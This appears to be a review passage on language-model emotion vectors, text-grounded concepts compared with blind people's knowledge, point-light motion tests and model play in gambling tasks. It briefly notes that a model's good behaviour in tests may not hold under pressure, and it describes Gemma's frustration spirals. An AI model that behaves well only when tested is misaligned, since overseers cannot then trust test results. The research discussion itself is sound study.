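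The second function of emotion is to reorganise how the mind works. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to act, and these changes last for the whole episode. Goldenberg and Gross call the evidence for this in Claude mixed, though their argument is closer to a denial. They point out that the network performs the same fixed computations whatever emotion it represents. In their view, an emotion vector affects the output just as any other feature of the context would.

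A defender of functional emotions could reply that an emotion vector could well change what a model attends to, because the model uses its current activations to calculate how much weight to give each earlier token, even though the order of computations is fixed. A model can also settle on an answer after a hundred tokens or ten thousand, although each token takes roughly the same amount of computing. The "unsettled" vector was active when Sonnet 4.5 kept rechecking its answers, but this is only a correlation. The changes in Sonnet 4.5's preferences also look somewhat like changes in motivation.

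Researchers could settle much of this by steering a model towards fear, then measuring where its attention goes, how long it deliberates and whether these changes last and fade together. Goldenberg and Gross would accept such evidence from a machine. They compare the machine to a frightened crowd, whose attention narrows and decisions speed up even though it has no single body.

### Stakes, history and values

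Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that emotion concepts affect what Claude does, but argues that a model can have an emotional character only if it also has something of its own at stake, an accumulated history of experiences that changes how it responds, and a model of itself that ties this history to lasting values. On this view, a robot that guards its battery but remembers nothing could have moments of something like fear but could never become brave or timid, and a system with memory but nothing at stake only stores data.

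For Zare, the stake must be something the system can't ignore, but it needn't be bodily, and in principle even text could provide it. An empty battery stops a robot whatever anyone writes, while a later sentence can override one that says the battery is low. Zare proposes giving an agent a budget of computing time that really runs out and checking whether this changes its planning in ways that a description of a budget doesn't.

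Sonnet 4.5 came close to this situation in a long programming session. The "desperate" vector became more active when the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. The token limit may well have been real, but information about it reached the model as text. If a false notice had the same effect, the real limit would not affect the model's planning until it cut the session short.

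Zare's argument about character draws on Aristotle, who distinguished people who do the right thing against their inclinations from people whose feelings and reasons agree. Both may return a lost wallet, but the first kind of person is more likely to give in when the temptation grows. Similarly, an AI model's good behaviour in a test doesn't show how it will behave under pressure. Zare describes a stable disposition as a kind of attractor.

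To test for character, Zare would disturb a model's activations for some time, stop, and see whether the model recovers in new situations that don't repeat the original instructions. Zare would also compare it with a model that behaves equally well only because a prompt tells it to. If both recover in the same way, the test hasn't found a difference in character. The experiment with frustrated replies doesn't meet this standard because the frustrated text stayed in the model's input, so the disturbance never stopped.

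Zare's three conditions are meant for character, and a system may not need character to reason steadily. A proof checker, for example, does so without it. The conditions are more relevant to an agent that works for months among people who try to pressure or flatter it. Even for such an agent, Zare points out that a vicious disposition can be as stable as a virtuous one, so someone still has to judge whether the state the agent returns to is good.

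## How human-like text-trained concepts and judgments are

Claude's emotion vectors match how people rate emotions fairly well. This isn't very surprising, because people write about their feelings often, and much less about which muscles they use to open a jar. If learning without a body leaves a gap in a model's concepts, the gap should be widest for things that people know mainly by sensing and doing.

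### Rating four thousand words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two large collections of human ratings. In one, 829 people rated words for qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture they are. In the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what a word stands for through six senses, including interoception, and through actions of five parts of the body. Xu and colleagues gave four language models nearly the same instructions as the human raters, then compared the models' ratings with the human ones on 18 scales, using about 4,400 words that appear in both collections.

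The 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text, while those of GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. When asked about the senses, the models kept replying that they had no body and couldn't experience anything, so the researchers asked how much human beings experience something instead of how much "you" do. High agreement therefore shows that a model can report what people experience.

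People also disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues checked whether a model's ratings differed from one person's more than another person's did. They did this for every model on every scale.

| Type of scale | Comparisons | Comparisons in which the model was as close to a person as other people were |
|---|---|---|
| General qualities, such as pleasantness or size | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
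| Bodily actions | 20 | 2 |

All six successes on the senses and actions belonged to GPT-4, and they included sight, touch and use of the hands.

A model could get each scale roughly right and still relate words to one another differently from people. For example, "pasta" and "roses" might both score highly for smell, but pasta is more like noodles once taste and appearance count too. When the researchers combined the scales, OpenAI's two models matched people almost as well on the senses as on general qualities (the correlation was about 0.02 lower), but much less well on bodily actions (0.21 lower). For Google's models, the correlation was more than 0.2 lower on both the senses and actions.

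Xu and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the models' results. People may seldom describe their movements in writing, or concepts of action may depend more on having performed the actions. Damage to the brain's motor cortex can impair people's processing of action words, which supports the second explanation for people. The first would be enough to explain the models' results, and if it is correct, better descriptions could close the gap between models and people without giving the models bodies.

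### What images add

A model's overall agreement with people doesn't show why the two differ. GPT-4 might rate the use of the torso inaccurately because it has no torso, or because few people write about theirs. Comparing models with and without a feature such as grounding is more informative. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if grounded and ungrounded models represent concepts in measurably the same way, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters to the task. If they differ, human data can show which is closer to people.

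Xu and colleagues reasoned that if images help, the image-trained models should improve most on scales closely related to sight. In the human ratings, how visual something is correlates at 0.69 with how easy it is to picture, but at only 0.02 with use of the torso. A scale's relation to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in how much agreement improved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and for 26% from PaLM to Gemini.

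GPT-4's agreement with people on how concrete words are rose from 0.71 to 0.93, but its agreement on how exciting they are stayed at 0.64. A general improvement in the model should have raised both scores, since both had room to rise. Its ratings for touch also moved closer to people's, although it had never touched anything, perhaps because how a surface looks gives clues to how it feels.

Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome this use of language models to separate what different kinds of experience contribute to concepts. However, comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 doesn't isolate the effect of training on images, because OpenAI also changed much else between the two models. DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4. Xu and colleagues take this as support for their main result, since DeepSeek-V3 was also weaker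 on the senses and actions. But its performance also suggests that better training on text could have produced some of the improvement they link to images.

### Knowing something and bringing it to mind

*Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction* (2025) reports that models can develop, from text alone, concepts that match people's judgments and even patterns of brain activity. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* compares GPT-4's ratings with people's for ambiguous words in context, such as "bat" in a sentence about baseball and in one about caves. GPT-4 reproduced the broad pattern of the human ratings, including a larger sensory difference between unrelated meanings than between related ones, though another effect was weaker than in the human data.

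Models look much less human-like when they have to choose what to mention. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) asked 21 models to freely list properties of abstract words. The models' lists correlated with people's at 0.37 at most, compared with more than 0.9 for the human benchmark. Agreement was better when models gave explicit ratings. The study also found features inside Google's Gemma models that relate to the senses, internal states and social life. The models seem to have at least some of the relevant knowledge, but they don't bring it up as people do.

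This matters for reasoning because a model is rarely asked directly about each fact a problem depends on. A model may agree, when asked, that a full saucepan is heavy, but still write a recipe that has a small child carry it to the table.

### What people born blind know about sight

People born blind offer a human comparison with text-trained AI. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found that they understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why (National Eye Institute, 2021). This contradicts the philosopher John Locke's view that a blind man might learn that marigolds are yellow and suppose that yellow is a texture. Barratt, a writer for the British Psychological Society, reports that the blind participants could also make such predictions about new objects based on what kind of object they were, and thinks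 this knowledge almost certainly came from language. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, notes that many blind people also know that red is closer to orange than to green.

Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) ran a close human parallel to the word-rating study in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*. They asked 17 people who had been blind from birth or early childhood, and 17 similar sighted people, to rate 100 Dutch nouns on six senses from 0 to 5. Like Xu and colleagues, they asked what people in general experience, because they assumed blind participants would otherwise rate sight 0 every time. The average rating for sight was 4.09 in the blind group and 4.36 in the sighted group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For touch, the blind group's average was higher, at 3.35 compared with 2.74. With so few participants, the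 study could have missed a modest difference in the sight ratings.

Blind and sighted people differ more when they have to make fine distinctions. The news site Inverse describes an earlier study in which 20 blind and 20 sighted adults ranked animals by size and sorted them by appearance. Speed and colleagues report that both groups thought elephants were larger than bears, but only the sighted group thought bears were larger than cows. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people also disagree more about how similar birds are than about how similar places are. Few people handle crows and doves, and people seldom discuss exactly how their shapes differ.

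Speed and colleagues mention another study in which most blind participants could correctly name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. Like the models that rated words better than they described them, these participants had knowledge that didn't guide what they did. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found a weaker version of this pattern, in which blind people judged red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people did.

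Similar answers can come from different processes, so a model that gives human-like answers may not have reached them the way people do. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes brain imaging in which the similarity between colours was reflected in the visual cortex of sighted people, but in regions involved in language in blind people.

Language can therefore supply a great deal of what sighted people know about colour, but it is worse at conveying details that nobody thinks to mention. It is uncertain how far this applies to models because, as Harnad points out, blind people have other senses to build on. There is also no similar comparison for movement and the body, where models do worst, because no group of people has grown up with language but no experience of moving or of having a body.

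### Dots that move like a person

A point-light display is a film of a person moving in the dark with small lights fixed to their joints. Viewers see someone walking or dancing, even though the film shows only dots. In their paper on giving models an internal body, Kadambi and colleagues gave several models a single still image of such a figure. An early Gemini 2.0 model identified it as a constellation. Later Gemini versions, including 2.5 Pro, did much better, but rotating the image by 20 degrees disrupted recognition in all three models they tried (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The example shows that the improvement was fragile, but one image can't show how often a model would fail.

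In *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models*, Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025) followed this with a larger test of moving figures, using 158 clips of one person and 70 of two people interacting. The table shows how often each model picked the right action from three options. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Model | One person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
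| GPT-5 | 41% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 41% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 37% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 41% |

With this many clips, a model that only guessed would typically score within about four points of 33% in the first column and six points in the second, so most of these scores are hard to tell from guessing. The human score was about 93%, but it comes from only two people.

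The models also received only eight small, consecutive frames from near the middle of each clip. At 30 frames a second, that is about a quarter of a second, during which a slow action such as mopping a floor would barely progress. Kadambi and colleagues acknowledge that so few frames may not contain enough information.

UCLA Health attributes people's success to a lifetime of moving in a body. But its press release also says newborns can recognise these figures as human, and newborns have had very little such experience. Babies may learn something from moving in the womb, or evolution may have made the ability innate.

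In *Flow Snapshot Neurons in Action* (2024), a video network designed to follow motion, with no physical feedback or emotion-like processing, recognised actions from moving dots much as people did, even with only five dots. Both the network and people did worse when the frames were shuffled or reversed. General-purpose models' failure at this task may therefore have more to do with how they process video than with having no body. They also have trouble with ordinary footage, and leading models averaged 55–58% on MotionBench, a test of fine movements in normal videos, according to Kadambi and colleagues.

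The same paper gives human scores for broader tests of physical reasoning. In EmbodiedEval, a model finds its way around simulated scenes, handles objects and answers questions about where things are. People succeeded 97% of the time, while GPT-4o, the best model tested, succeeded 25% of the time. On ECBench, which asks about scenes from a first-person view, people scored about 95% and GPT-4o scored 50%. Models designed for embodied tasks scored lower, at roughly 21–35%, so training on such tasks didn't automatically help.

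GPT-4o came out in 2024, and newer models may have narrowed these gaps considerably. The kinds of mistakes models make may be more informative than their scores. On a third test, EmbodiedBench, models did well on high-level tasks but poorly on low-level ones. This fits the word ratings, where the models did worst on bodily action.

### Models at the gambling table

In the Iowa Gambling Task, players learn to avoid two decks of cards that lose money in the long run. It is the experiment most closely associated with the idea that good decisions need bodily signals. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave the task to five models and 120 people. They reworded the instructions and changed the payoffs so that the models couldn't rely on having read about the original.

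All five models, including the text-only DeepSeek-R1, did better than the people. DeepSeek-R1 came close to the best known strategies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest typical score, and OpenAI's o4-mini was the most consistent across runs. The models performed well without a body, as did the simple program that kept an estimate for each deck.

The models didn't play like people, though. By the last ten rounds, people were choosing about equally between the two good decks, which pay the same in the long run. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini preferred the one with rarer penalties, while o4-mini and R1 preferred the one with smaller, more frequent penalties. Li and colleagues suggest that models are more sensitive to how often penalties occur. A simpler possibility is that the models nearly always chose whichever deck had done best for them so far, so a small early lead would settle the choice.

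Li and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model of learning to the choices of both the people and the language models. By its estimates, the language models relied more on accumulated results and chose their preferred deck more reliably than people did. Four of the language models, all except GPT-4o, also reacted more strongly to losses than people did, even though psychologists usually regard strong reactions to losses as a human bias.

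In a second game, the Cambridge Gambling Task, a player sees ten red and blue boxes, one of which hides a coin. The player chooses a colour and decides how much to bet. With six red boxes and four blue, the models almost always chose red, the better choice, while people didn't always do so. A person who chooses red 80% of the time would be right in 56% of rounds (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4), and so would a model that imitated them perfectly. Someone who always chooses red would be right in 60%.

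People adjusted their bets to the odds more than the models did. They staked about 25% of their points when the split was six to four, and much more when it was nearly all one colour. Whatever the odds, o4-mini and R1 bet around 90%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly bet less than 30%. o4-mini and R1 had the highest scores in the experiment, and Gemini scored lower than the people.

Betting heavily can still be fragile. Suppose a player starts with 100 points and makes ten bets at six-to-four odds, winning or losing the stake each time and carrying the balance forward.

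| Share of points staked | Average final points | Final points after six wins and four losses | Chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 163 | 121 | 63% |
| 90% | 523 | 0.5 | 17% |

The bold player has a much higher average because a few lucky runs win enormous amounts, but the most likely result, six wins and four losses, leaves the player with almost nothing. Following the same rule every time in this invented game makes the player's behaviour predictable, but the outcomes still vary wildly. The more cautious human bet would be better for anyone who has to keep playing.

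Nothing in these results suggests that the models simply absorbed human biases from text. If they had, their bets should have resembled people's, or at least one another's. The models may still be able to describe those biases accurately. Li and colleagues asked the models to play, whereas Xu and colleagues asked them what people experience, and a model could answer questions about people well while behaving differently itself. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may play differently.

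### Steady without being human-like

The blind participants who thought cows were as big as bears had a somewhat different concept of a bear from sighted people, but nobody would expect this to cause errors when they planned a journey or did their accounts. Similarly, a language model with a poor idea of what people do with their torsos can carry out a long calculation without letting an error grow. Its unusual concepts become a problem when the task depends on them, such as when it has to tell someone how to lift a heavy box. Even then, the result may be one bad piece of advice rather than a series of growing errors.

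Copying people more closely can make a system less stable. Gemma's spirals of frustration, for example, were human-like. A model that copied the healthy people in the coin-toss experiment, who grew cautious after a loss, would also be more human-like but earn less.

Whether a model should share human weaknesses depends on its use. A psychologist who wants to use a model in place of human volunteers needs it to hesitate, overreact and pick the wrong colour about as often as people do, though Li and colleagues warn against using current models this way. A company that wants a model to keep its books would prefer one without these weaknesses.
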